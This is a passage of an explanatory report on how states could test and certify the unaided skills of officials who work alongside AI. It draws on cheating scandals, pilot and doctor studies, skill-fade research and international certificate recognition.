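News of the Malmstrom case helped to expose older cheating at a Navy reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina. In February 2014 a sailor reported that instructors there were cheating on a qualification exam. The press reports about Malmstrom had made the sailor more worried about being caught, according to *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014). The cheating had lasted at least seven years at the site, which had about 300 instructors.

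Someone had removed a Navy computer file containing all 600 answers to the five versions of the exam. Ringleaders also told candidates which version they would get. The Navy used the five versions in a predictable order and had barely changed them since 2004, although its rules required frequent changes. Of the 78 sailors implicated, the Navy expelled 34 and exonerated 32, while 10 remained under criminal investigation.

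Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, reports that seven of the sailors who knew about the cheating scheme kept quiet for fear of repercussions. The Navy introduced stronger controls over access to the exam. The stolen file covered all five versions of the exam, so choosing among them at random would have helped only a little.

Inspectors can look for leaks by mixing new cases with ones they have used before. If officials catch 95% of forgeries in the old cases but only 60% in new ones of similar difficulty, the old cases have probably leaked. This method doesn't require a whistleblower or access to anyone's phone.

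The people who write a test sometimes cause a leak themselves by sending it out for review. In August 2012 government inspectors emailed a knowledge test to the company that ran Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, so it could check the questions for accuracy. The company forwarded it to the firm that supplied the guards, whose officers distributed it as a study aid. At about 11pm the night before the test, an inspector noticed a copy in the patrol vehicle of the official escorting him.

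The guards' superiors denied any intent to cheat, but the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) described their denials as hard to believe. The inspectors rewrote the test. Afterwards they began using emails that recipients could not forward, and at least once they checked questions in person.

They had sent the test to the company because government officials at such sites often knew too little about the guards' work to check the test. Rival states would have the same problem, since the inspected state's own experts know its visa rules best. Those experts could review the cases on the morning of the test and stay with the inspectors, without phones, until the last candidate finishes.

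### Firms that need their staff to pass

Auditors have to pass exams to keep their licences, and their firms need licensed staff. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined EY, one of the four largest audit firms, $100 million. Nearly 50 employees had shared answer keys to ethics exams between 2017 and 2021, according to Tax Notes (2022). The SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) adds that other employees had cheated on courses required to keep their licences.

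EY also told SEC investigators that it had no current problem with cheating, when it had received a report of possible cheating. It did not correct the statement after its own inquiry confirmed the cheating. The settlement required EY to hire two independent consultants, one to review its ethics policies and the other to examine why it had misled the regulator.

*US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating* (Ho, 2024) reports that more than 500 people at the firm took part in cheating on internal training exams between 2017 and 2022. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States, fined the firm $25 million. The firm had known since June 2020 of answer sharing at a service centre it used, but did almost nothing to investigate its own staff until a whistleblower came forward in July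 2022.

The firm then told the regulator that it had not known of any answer sharing by its staff before that report. The PCAOB (2024) found that this was false because members of the two boards that reviewed the statement had shared answers themselves. The PCAOB permanently barred the former head of the firm's audit practice from working for the firms it registers. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

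In June 2025 the PCAOB (2025) sanctioned the Dutch branches of Deloitte, PwC and EY, with fines totalling $8.5 million, after finding misconduct by hundreds of people at each. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, placed all three firms under intensive supervision and made them investigate the causes. All four of the largest Dutch audit firms had therefore had the same problem for years, so an employer's statement that it has found no cheating is very weak evidence that none occurred.

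Whistleblowers exposed the Navy ring and the cheating at KPMG Netherlands. An agreement on AI could give officials a confidential way to contact inspectors, but it shouldn't rely on officials using it. Someone who reports their own government to a rival's inspectors may face prosecution for treason, a far greater risk than an auditor takes.

### Choosing who is tested

An employer can also cheat even if every candidate tested passes honestly. It can leave weak staff off the roster, train one crew especially for the test, or put its best people on duty when inspectors come.

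In a test in June 2003, the guards at Y-12 defeated all four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted that they would clearly lose two. The surprising result raised suspicions of cheating, and the site manager began an inquiry. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two guards had watched the simulations the day before the test. It concluded that the results were unreliable.

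Several current and former guards then described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had replaced weaker guards with better prepared ones and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby during exercises, and that some participants had disabled the sensors that recorded simulated hits. The investigators found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees identified by witnesses denied sharing secret information.

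The guards' company acknowledged that it had used standby staff in the past. It introduced a "snapshot", in which managers record where every guard is at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions. The Inspector General also recommended stronger barriers between the people who plan a test and those who take it, because the company had been doing both.

There is statistical evidence of the same behaviour in US nursing homes, whose annual inspections are officially unannounced. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) used payroll data from nearly every home in the country to compare staffing around inspections with staffing on similar days. On the peak day, nurses at an average home worked 10.2 more hours in total, and nurse assistants worked 6.6 more. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients and temporarily discharged 4% more, which left fewer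 patients per staff member.

Almost all of these changes disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings were still somewhat informative, because Chen and Dillender estimate that staying at a home with an above-average rating reduced the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points. If every home improves its performance for the inspectors, the better ones may still rank higher. But a delegation limit would require a state to meet a fixed standard, and a ranking can't show whether the state meets that standard on an ordinary day.

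The pattern would not have shown up in earlier staffing figures. VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) explains that homes reported those figures, which covered only a short period around the inspection, themselves. The government now uses payroll data in its ratings, and these data also showed a large drop in staffing at weekends. Inspectors of visa offices should therefore sometimes arrive on a Sunday or at night.

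The interval between visits has to be unpredictable too. If inspectors never return within eight months, a state can neglect training for most of that time. If each week carried a 4% chance of a visit, the state would average about two visits a year and face the same risk the week after an inspection as at any other time.

### Which defences need the employer's cooperation

Some defences fail as soon as the employer wants to deceive the inspectors. Others need only access to the workplace.

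| Defence | What it helps to prevent | If the employer is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring staff computers | Hidden AI help | Fails, because the employer controls the monitoring |
| Switching off AI at the provider | Hidden AI help | Fails if the employer controls the provider or has another model |
| Payroll matching | Rosters that omit weak staff | Works only if someone independent can confirm the payroll |
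| Draws from people on shift | Show crews and selective rosters | Works if inspectors can record who is at each post on arrival |
| Short notice | Substitutions and last-minute coaching | Works if the notice is too short to bring in replacements |
| Rooms and equipment controlled by the examiner | Hidden help and tampering | Works if the employer allows searches and the inspectors' equipment |

Matching payroll against the roster is simple when the payroll records haven't been falsified. If a ministry pays 60 people as visa officers but lists only 40 on its roster, the inspectors can add the other 20 to the draw. For a private firm, tax records provide an independent check. A state controls its own tax records, so inspectors should also look for officials who appear in building access logs or past visa decisions but not on the roster.

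Inspectors should draw candidates from the people on shift and give little notice, because each measure depends on the other. Suppose a state has trained one crew in ten for the test. A random surprise visit would find a trained crew on duty 10% of the time, and the chance of finding one on both of two independent visits would be 1%. With a day's notice, the state could put a trained crew on duty for every inspection. Inspectors should record for themselves who is on shift as soon as they arrive, before anyone can change places, and explain any later absence in their report. If a candidate says they are ill, inspectors should test them after the candidate returns to work.

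Examiners can supply computers without network connections, collect phones and watches, and inspect glasses and hearing aids. The inspected state may worry that a rival's computers contain spying equipment, so inspectors could bring several identical machines and let the state choose some at random to take apart before candidates use the rest. Candidates also need time to practise on the unfamiliar machines, or the security measures will cause false fails.

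## What a pass predicts, and for how long

Even if the examiners are honest and nobody cheats, an official's pass describes one day's performance on tasks that the official probably expected. Parties to an agreement on AI need to know whether that official could take over from the software months later, without warning, when the problem may look nothing like the test. Research on pilots and doctors suggests that a pass has some predictive value, but less if candidates could rehearse the test, and less still after a long period without practice.

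### Expected and unexpected emergencies

In 2013 Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published an experiment on what airline emergency drills achieve. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the experiment, explains that they tested eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator on three emergencies that airlines drill regularly: an aerodynamic stall, a sudden shift in the wind and an engine failure on take-off. All eighteen responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met in training, and they often struggled or made critical errors.

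The pilots knew the right responses, since they gave them when each emergency came as expected. Geven argues that ordinary drills leave out the step of recognising an emergency in its many possible forms. An examiner who announces an engine failure has already done that step for the candidate, as has one who tells visa officials that the fraud software is off and that some of the next applications contain forged bank statements.

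*Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* reports a similar result. Airline pilots received a briefing on how to recover from a stall and later faced one without warning in a simulator. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped.

*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reactions that may be involved. Startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, and it lasts longer when they have to revise their understanding of the situation. It can occur without startle, for example when automation fails subtly. People who check AI output will rarely encounter anything that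 startles them, so their tests should provoke surprise.

### Whether unpredictable practice helps

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested a remedy on twenty airline pilots. They divided the pilots into two groups of ten, largely at random, and had both groups practise on a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that most of the pilots knew little about. Each pilot flew 14 short runs, about half an hour in total, in which an engine or the rudder failed.

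One group's practice was predictable. Before each set of runs, the researchers told these pilots what would fail and how to respond, and the pilots repeated the same failure several times before moving on to the next. The researchers told the other group only that something would go wrong. They mixed up the order of this group's failures, varied the timing, the wind and which engine failed, and explained each problem only after the pilots had met it once.

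Every pilot then flew a circuit at an unfamiliar airport. The right engine lost more than half its thrust during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Landing required a solution that neither group had practised. At low speed the controls can't counteract uneven thrust, so the pilots had to land fast, come down steeply with little power, or reduce power on the good engine.

Nine of the ten pilots who had practised unpredictably landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had practised predictably. In the predictable group, four pilots lost control in the air, and three reacted to a loss of control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

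During practice, the group given unpredictable practice had taken longer to identify the failures, so an examiner who watched only that stage might have rated the less prepared group higher. An employer who wants high scores on a familiar test has a reason to choose practice that prepares people worse for unfamiliar problems.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled a false airspeed reading, a surprise unrelated to their practice. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots more about uneven thrust rather than making them better at handling surprises in general. If so, how an official handles an unexpected forged passport is weak evidence of how they would handle a sudden flood of applications, and examiners need to use several kinds of surprise. The experiment was also small, and because the test followed soon after the practice, nobody knows how long the advantage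 lasted.

Two larger studies also found benefits from training. *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions* (Gillen, 2016) tested 40 volunteer crews from a US airline. Every second crew received a briefing and simulator practice on handling startling events, but neither covered the exact situations in the tests. One test combined low fuel with an unexpected aborted landing, and the other combined a loss of flight data with an engine fire alarm. The trained crews flew significantly better. However, all the crews had just finished their regular refresher training, so they may have performed better than they would on an ordinary working day.

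The Netherlands Aerospace Centre worked with the airline KLM on a technique for recovering from surprise. In its study *Startle Effect Management*, forty KLM pilots learned the technique within the time of a normal refresher session. They became better at collecting information after an unexpected event, and classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone. But the researchers concluded that the pilots would need more repetition for the technique to remain effective.

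### Comparable tests and surprising tests

Standard scenarios make results comparable between officials and from year to year. But candidates learn to expect them, so a high score may show only that the candidates rehearsed.

Surprise scenarios create the opposite problem. Suppose competent officials pass one unexpected scenario 95% of the time and another only 70% of the time. A state whose officials draw the harder one will have six times as many false fails, and it will reasonably complain. A scenario also stops being a surprise once the first candidate has described it to the others.

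Inspectors can reduce the conflict by giving everyone they draw from the roster the same unexpected scenario on the same morning and keeping the candidates apart until all have finished. Testing pilots this way is expensive because each needs a simulator, but it is easy to test officials who need only a desk and a computer. The next inspection would need a new scenario. The parties could try both scenarios on people outside the roster and adjust the pass mark for any difference in difficulty.

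Another solution is to test the same skill each time and vary everything else, as the Delft researchers did. A designer could require candidates to notice that an applicant's income doesn't match their bank records, but change the documents, the country and when the mismatch appears in the session. Some sessions should contain no planted problem, because otherwise candidates will know that something is wrong and only have to find it.

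*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes how researchers deliberately surprised pilots with events that were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain immediately. For officials who normally work with AI, a suitable event might be a tool that keeps running but silently stops checking one type of document. An examiner would record how long the officials took to notice and what they did with the cases the tool had already cleared.

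The best test probably has a standard part and an unexpected part, scored separately. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the state had trained its officials for the exam, just as a gap between scores on old and new cases suggests a leak.

### Whether exam results predict outcomes

Simulator experiments show how people perform in other simulations. To find out whether tests predict results in real work, researchers need many people who took the same exam and a reliable record of what happened afterwards, and medicine has both.

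In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Bradley Gray and colleagues examined 6,898 US hospitalists, doctors who specialise in caring for hospital patients. They linked each doctor's score on the internal medicine certification exam to the outcomes of 455,120 hospital stays by older patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Compared with patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, those whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%) and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within that time.

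Since about 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, an 8% reduction means roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. That difference matters a great deal across a health system but is too small to predict how any one doctor's patients will fare.

The researchers also examined the ratings that supervisors had given the same doctors at the end of their training. High overall ratings were not associated with better outcomes on any measure, perhaps because supervisors hesitate to give low ratings to people they work with. The outside exam did predict patient deaths. This difference supports testing a rival's officials instead of accepting their managers' assessments.

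An earlier study by John Norcini and colleagues (2014) found a similar relationship for the medical licensing exam. They examined 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. The 2,525 doctors involved had all graduated from medical schools outside the United States. A 20-point increase in the clinical knowledge score, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 4% lower risk of death.

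Those were written exams. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) studied a test closer to a demonstration, in which an examiner graded Canadian doctors as they examined actors playing patients. The study followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec for two to twelve years of practice. A communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with a 38% higher rate of complaints that regulators upheld or otherwise kept on file after investigating. A practical test can therefore predict some kinds of trouble for years afterward, although complaints also depend on which patients a doctor sees and how readily they complain.

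All these results are open to confounding, where something else affects both the score and the outcome. For example, doctors with high scores may get jobs at better hospitals, where patients would do well under any doctor. Gray and colleagues dealt with this by comparing doctors within the same hospital and adjusting for patients' characteristics. Studying hospitalists also helped, because their patients usually get whoever is on duty. But the adjustment can't remove every difference. Doctors with high scores might work more day shifts, when more colleagues are available to help.

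Confounding by the doctor's character is harder to remove. Careful people may both study hard for exams and check their patients' charts twice. If so, the exam predicts good care without measuring the skills that produce it. This hardly matters to someone choosing a doctor, but it matters a great deal under an agreement on AI, because a state that needs its officials to pass will drill them on the exam. If the score mostly reflects carefulness, drilling will raise it without improving the work, and the relationship between scores and performance found in doctors may not hold for those officials.

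The studies also provide little evidence about the pass mark. Every doctor in Norcini's sample had passed, because doctors who fail the exam can't get a licence. Higher scores went with fewer deaths, but researchers can't tell how patients would have fared with doctors who failed. Under an agreement on AI, the state could test the pass mark by letting some officials who fail keep working under supervision and comparing their decisions with those of officials who pass.

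### How unaided skills fade

A test result also loses predictive value with time, probably faster if the person works with automation every day. Gan and Gan cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school. But the study compared different pilots at one time, so it didn't measure how quickly any one of them lost skill.

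Some skills last much longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and at one stage had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. A copilot carried out instructions but gave no advice.

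| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival, flying by hand without computed guidance | 1 of 48 |
| Holding assigned altitude in the same conditions | 5 of 48 |
| Holding assigned speed in the same conditions | 7 of 48 |
| Setting the final approach course without the navigation computer | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
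| Staying above the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

The pilots were better at flying by hand than at navigating. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant navigational error. They had no trouble with the old radio equipment, but made mistakes because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next.

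The researchers also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not cross-check the other instruments. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots did so four or more times. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised diagnosing such failures in refresher training did no better, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

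These were working airline pilots, so they had presumably passed their regular checks. Their results suggest that a check of mostly manual flying would miss the skills that had faded most. The work people would take over from AI, such as judging visa applications or identifying aircraft, is closer to navigation and diagnosis than to steering. But 16 pilots are a small sample, and there were no earlier scores to compare with, so some of these pilots may never have navigated well.

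In a 1971 experiment that avoided that problem, researchers trained pilots to a set standard, stopped their flying and tested them again after four months. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These pilots had stopped flying entirely, whereas airline pilots can at least follow what the automation is doing. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigational errors (a correlation of 0.56). Paying attention to the automation may preserve some skill, or more skilled pilots may find it easier to stay attentive.

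### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that using AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

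A fall this large would be unlikely to occur by chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result does not come from beginners who had never learned to work without AI. The date of each colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used AI, which makes it less likely that doctors saved the AI for difficult patients.

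The main objection is that other changes could explain the result. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas even if their skill were intact. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. Gan and Gan caution that the study cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of cases.

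The examinations with AI add to the doubt, because doctors who used it found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, also below the original 28.4%. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, this rate should have risen. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the workload affected everyone. Three months also seems too short for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have become less vigilant when they knew the AI was off.

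The study is a good reason to test for skill loss, but a poor basis for estimating how fast it happens. A demonstration could settle much of the argument. Doctors could examine recordings of equal difficulty, under the same time limit, before and after months of working with AI. The mix of patients and the pressure of the clinic could not then explain a decline, and a comparison group without AI would help rule out other causes.

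### Setting the retest interval

How often to retest depends on how far above the requirement people start, how quickly they lose skill and how long retraining takes. Gan and Gan work through an example in which 10% of a capability disappears in each period, so that 90% survives. After three periods without practice, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, remains. Someone who must still meet the requirement at that point has to start at 1/0.729, or about 1.37 times the requirement. In general:

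starting level = requirement / (share that survives each period)ⁿ

Here n is the number of periods, which could be months or years. The 10% loss is hypothetical. An agreement should use a rate measured for the task it covers, because the result depends heavily on that rate.

| Share that survives each period | Starting level needed to last three periods | How long a start at 1.2 times the requirement lasts |
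|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.17 times the requirement | 3.6 periods |
| 90% | 1.37 times | 1.7 periods |
| 80% | 1.95 times | 0.8 periods |

Someone who only just meets the requirement on test day falls below it as soon as any skill fades. The parties can set the pass mark higher than the requirement, or make officials practise enough between tests to offset the loss. A recency rule that counts unaided work would require such practice.

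A large margin in capability can make only a small difference to a test score. Suppose the parties measure capability as the square of d′, the detection measure used for the visa test, and require officials to catch 90% of forgeries at a 5% false-alarm rate. An official with 1.37 times that capability would catch about 96%. That difference is less than two standard errors in a test with 100 forged and 100 genuine applications, so one such test can't reliably show which officials have the margin.

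The interval must also leave time to act on a bad result. If a margin lasts three quarters and retraining takes one, an official tested at the end of the third quarter will be below the requirement throughout the retraining. Testing after two quarters would allow the training to take effect in time. Gan and Gan make the same point about emergencies, where a promise to start retraining once the software fails doesn't help with decisions that people must make before the training works.

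To measure the rate of loss, researchers could test officials, keep them from practising the task unaided, and test them again on new cases. If each test had 100 forged and 100 genuine applications, detecting a 10% loss after one period would take about 50 people. After three periods, the loss would be large enough to detect with about seven, but testing a small group only after a long gap would reveal little about whether people forget steadily or lose most of their skill in the first few weeks. The formula assumes a steady rate, so if the early loss is faster, the first retest should come sooner than the formula implies.

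People also forget at different speeds, so an interval that suits the average official will be too long for some. A cautious agreement would start by testing cognitive tasks quarterly and manual ones less often, then lengthen an interval only if scores held up. At least some tests should be unannounced, so that they measure everyday skill rather than a week of revision.

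## Making certificates comparable across firms and countries

Even when a test is honest and the pass is recent, people who did not see it need a reason to trust the result. Sending foreign examiners to every test would be expensive, so most international systems let each state test its own people. Other states accept the certificates because auditors have checked how the issuing state trains and examines. A small team of auditors can vouch for hundreds of thousands of people this way but sees very few of them perform.

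### From competence table to accepted certificate

Ships' officers often train in one country and work on ships registered in another. The International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), adopted in 1978, sets the terms on which states accept each other's certificates. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, oversees it. The detailed rules first appeared in IMO's *Adoption Of The Seafarers' Training, Certification And Watchkeeping Code* (1995), and later amendments have kept the basic design:

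1. Tables list each competence in four columns: the task, the knowledge and skill it requires, the acceptable ways to demonstrate it, and the criteria for judging the performance.
2. Each state trains and examines its own candidates. Its assessors must be qualified in the task and have practical experience of assessing.
3. At least every five years, qualified people independent of the activity evaluate the state's training, testing and certification. The state reports their findings to IMO within six months, including any deficiencies and remedies.
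4. A panel of experts, normally no more than five, compares the state's reports with the convention and gives its views in confidence. IMO then publishes a list of states that comply, often called the white list.
5. The flag state, where a ship is registered, issues an endorsement recognising the officer's foreign certificate. It must first confirm that the issuing state meets the convention's requirements.

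The STCW tables are imprecise in places. An officer can demonstrate position-fixing through an exam combined with evidence from service at sea, a training ship, a simulator or laboratory equipment. One criterion is that the officer fixes the position "within the limits of acceptable instrument/system errors", but the table gives no figure, so two states could both follow it and disagree about whether the same officer should pass. The US private pilot standards, by contrast, allow 100 feet of altitude error in a steep turn.

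The checks on states also have limits. Evaluators may come from the state they evaluate, provided they are outside the unit concerned. The expert panel relies on what the state has reported and does not observe exams. Officers must renew their certificates every five years, but a year of approved sea service in that time can replace a test of professional competence.

*Directive (EU) 2022/993* (2022) normally allows member states to recognise certificates only from countries that IMO has found to comply. The EU also assesses those countries centrally, with inspections by the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). Every ten years, it reassesses countries that supply few seafarers.

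### Gaps in the convention

IMO began reviewing the convention in 2024 and has identified more than 400 gaps, according to its *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*. It aims to finish the revision in 2029 or 2030.

The system relies on independent evaluations, but the rules for them have several gaps. IMO's *Template and additional information for the submission of proposals for phase 2* (2025) notes that the convention sets no criteria for who counts as a "qualified person" to carry them out. It is also unclear whether evaluators must cover every training provider, or whether an ordinary commercial audit of a quality-management system is enough. One state could therefore send experts into every school while another hired a firm to check office procedures, and both could report a clean evaluation.

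The competence tables are also worded inconsistently, requiring "knowledge" of some subjects, "thorough knowledge" of others and "ability to use" certain equipment. One state might test thorough knowledge of collision rules with a written paper, and another with a simulated near miss. IMO now wants the amendments to use such terms consistently.

The European Commission's *Union submission to the International Maritime Organization's 1st Intersessional Working Group* (2024) describes other inconsistencies. For some safety certificates, the convention requires candidates to meet a standard of competence, but the certificate states only that they attended a course. Seafarers must prove every five years that they have kept up certain skills, yet the certificates for those skills need not have an expiry date. States also disagree about which simulator training is mandatory, so they apply the simulator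 standards to different courses.

The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) reports that a working group provisionally agreed to let simulator training replace up to three months of the sea service officers need for their first certificate. If only some states use this option, officers with the same certificate will have spent different amounts of time at sea. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) records India's objection that the evidence is too weak to justify such a change. Supporters replied that simulators can expose trainees to more kinds of ships and emergencies. Comparing officers with and without the reduced sea service on the same demonstration would be a good way to settle the dispute.

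IMO's *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025) reports that the sub-committee has also concluded that the present oversight system is unsustainable. The sub-committee wants to merge that system with IMO's general audits of member states, and may lengthen the time between evaluations from five years to nine. If a fault is equally likely to arise at any time, the average wait until the next evaluation would then rise from 2.5 years to 4.5. The sub-committee is also considering grades for the white list, which would let other states see a country's decline before it led to removal.

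### Seventeen years of inspections in the Philippines

The Philippines became the world's largest supplier of seafarers in 2021. In *Aligning Philippine seafarer education with EMSA directives*, Chibana (2024) counts 169,485 officers with valid licences at the end of 2022, along with 83 maritime colleges, 85 training institutions and 32 assessment centres. European inspectors examined the system that trains and assesses these officers, because no foreign inspectorate could regularly examine them all.

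European auditors first came to the Philippines in 2006 and kept finding problems, according to Journal Online's *Europe to recognize Pinoy seafarers' certificates*. After an audit in October 2013, the Philippines passed a law that put one agency, the Maritime Industry Authority (MARINA), in charge of complying with the STCW convention on seafarers' training and certification. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *DFA obtains European reprieve for Filipino seafarers* describes how Philippine ambassadors lobbied European governments for time to implement the law.

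EMSA inspected the Philippines again from 24 February to 13 March 2020 and completed its report in January 2021. In December 2021 the European Commission warned that it would stop recognising Philippine certificates unless the country took serious measures, according to Marine Insight's *European Commission Will Continue To Recognise Filipino Seafarer's Certificates*.

The full findings were confidential, but the EU's delegation in Manila, quoted in Manila Bulletin's *EU says PH seafarers education fails to meet standards*, disclosed problems with examination methods, simulators, on-board training and the monitoring of schools. MARINA's *2022 Philippine Response* (2022) lists nine shortcomings and 23 more detailed grievances. For example, the curriculum for senior engineers referred to all 14 required competences but left out some of the knowledge and skills that the convention lists under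 them, which an auditor who only counted competences would have missed.

MARINA and the higher education commission wrote new standard curricula, ordered colleges to revise their teaching plans, and threatened to sanction those that did not comply. The new curriculum began with first-year students in 2022. Students in later years stayed on the previous programme with revised course content, and officers already at sea had trained before any of these changes.

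On 31 March 2023 the European Commission decided to keep recognising Philippine seafarers' certificates, despite remaining concerns about private schools (The Maritime Executive, *EU Drops Proposed Ban of Filipino Seafarers Over Training Deficiencies*, 2023). The decision protected the jobs of almost 50,000 Filipino officers on European ships. It came with conditions (Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, *Statement on the EU's Decision to Continue to Recognize Seafarer Certificates*, 2023). The EU later committed €4 million to a three-year assistance project (The Maritime Executive, *EU to Support Philippines for Seafarer Training and Certification*, 2024).

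The threat of losing recognition led to new laws and curricula, but the process took 17 years from the first inspection. The Philippines was on IMO's white list when European inspectors found these problems. The EU had few other threats available, and withdrawing recognition would have deprived its own shipping companies of officers they needed.

Withdrawal would also have been a poor remedy for incompetence. A Commission spokesperson told DW that existing certificates would have remained valid until they expired, for up to five years, so any officers who were below standard could have kept sailing. Many officers would eventually have lost their jobs because of faults in their schools' paperwork, even if they were competent. Testing a random sample would have helped to show whether the officers were competent. An agreement on AI should therefore provide for such tests before it allows one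 side to reject all of the other's certificates.

### Pakistan's pilot licences

In June 2020, a month after an airliner crash in Karachi killed 97 of the 99 people on board, Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots had not taken their licensing exams themselves. An inquiry had begun after an earlier accident, when investigators noticed that the exam date on a pilot's licence was a public holiday. Inspectors for an AI agreement could easily make similar checks by comparing test dates with holidays, leave and duty lists.

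The European Union Aviation Safety Agency suspended Pakistan International Airlines' permission to fly to Europe from 1 July 2020. It had lost confidence in the Pakistani regulator's ability to oversee airlines and had found faults in the airline's own safety management. Several other countries grounded pilots who held Pakistani licences.

Two weeks later, the head of the Pakistani regulator told his Omani counterpart that all the licences the regulator had issued were genuine. After reviewing the 262 cases, it cancelled 50 licences and suspended 32. The minister's figure may therefore have been about three times too high, and many honest pilots had come under suspicion. But foreign regulators had to rely on a review by the organisation whose exams had failed.

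EASA lifted the suspension on 29 November 2024, after more than four years, and the airline resumed flights to Paris in January 2025. The United Kingdom removed Pakistan from its own list of banned carriers in July 2025.

Pakistan's case could discourage other governments from admitting fraud, because its minister disclosed the problem himself and a more secretive government might have avoided some of the consequences. An agreement on AI should treat a state that reports cheating in its own tests more leniently than one that conceals it, for example by ordering retests and leaving the state's other certificates valid.

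### Forged certificates and genuine ones

People can forge a state's certificates even if its exams are honest. In 2001 researchers at the Seafarers International Research Centre in Cardiff, working for IMO, counted 12,635 cases of forged certificates. IMO received reports of just over 150 cases detected in 2023 and 2024, but the lower figure doesn't show that forgery has become rare, because the researchers searched for cases, whereas IMO now depends on what states choose to report.

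IMO has found that the convention doesn't require a way to check certificates in real time or include provisions for states to share information about fraud. Shipping organisations are building their own tools. In November 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined ISF Verify, a platform for checking certificates, according to The Maritime Executive's *The ITF Endorses a Global Seafarer Certification Network*.

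A register can expose forged certificates, but not genuine ones that an official should never have issued. In 2001 David Cockroft, then head of the International Transport Workers' Federation, bought a genuine first officer's certificate from Panama despite having no seafaring qualifications. Even a perfect register would have shown it as valid. In an agreement between states, genuine but unearned certificates are a greater danger than forgeries, because the state itself may be complicit in issuing them.

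### One English scale, many tests

Pilots and air traffic controllers on international routes must meet a shared standard for English. They must speak and understand it well enough to deal with unexpected events. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, adopted the requirement in 2003 and began to apply it in 2008, with extra time for states that were not ready.

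ICAO's scale has six levels and covers pronunciation, grammatical structure, vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interaction. A candidate's overall level is the lowest of the six scores, so excellent vocabulary cannot make up for poor comprehension. Candidates need at least Level 4. ICAO recommends retesting people at Level 4 every three years and people at Level 5 every six. People at Level 6 need no retest.

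ICAO did not write a common test. Each state decides which tests to accept, and the tests differ in their tasks, length and examiners. A candidate can earn a "Level 4" through a recorded interview about aviation or a simulated radio exchange, although the two measure somewhat different abilities.

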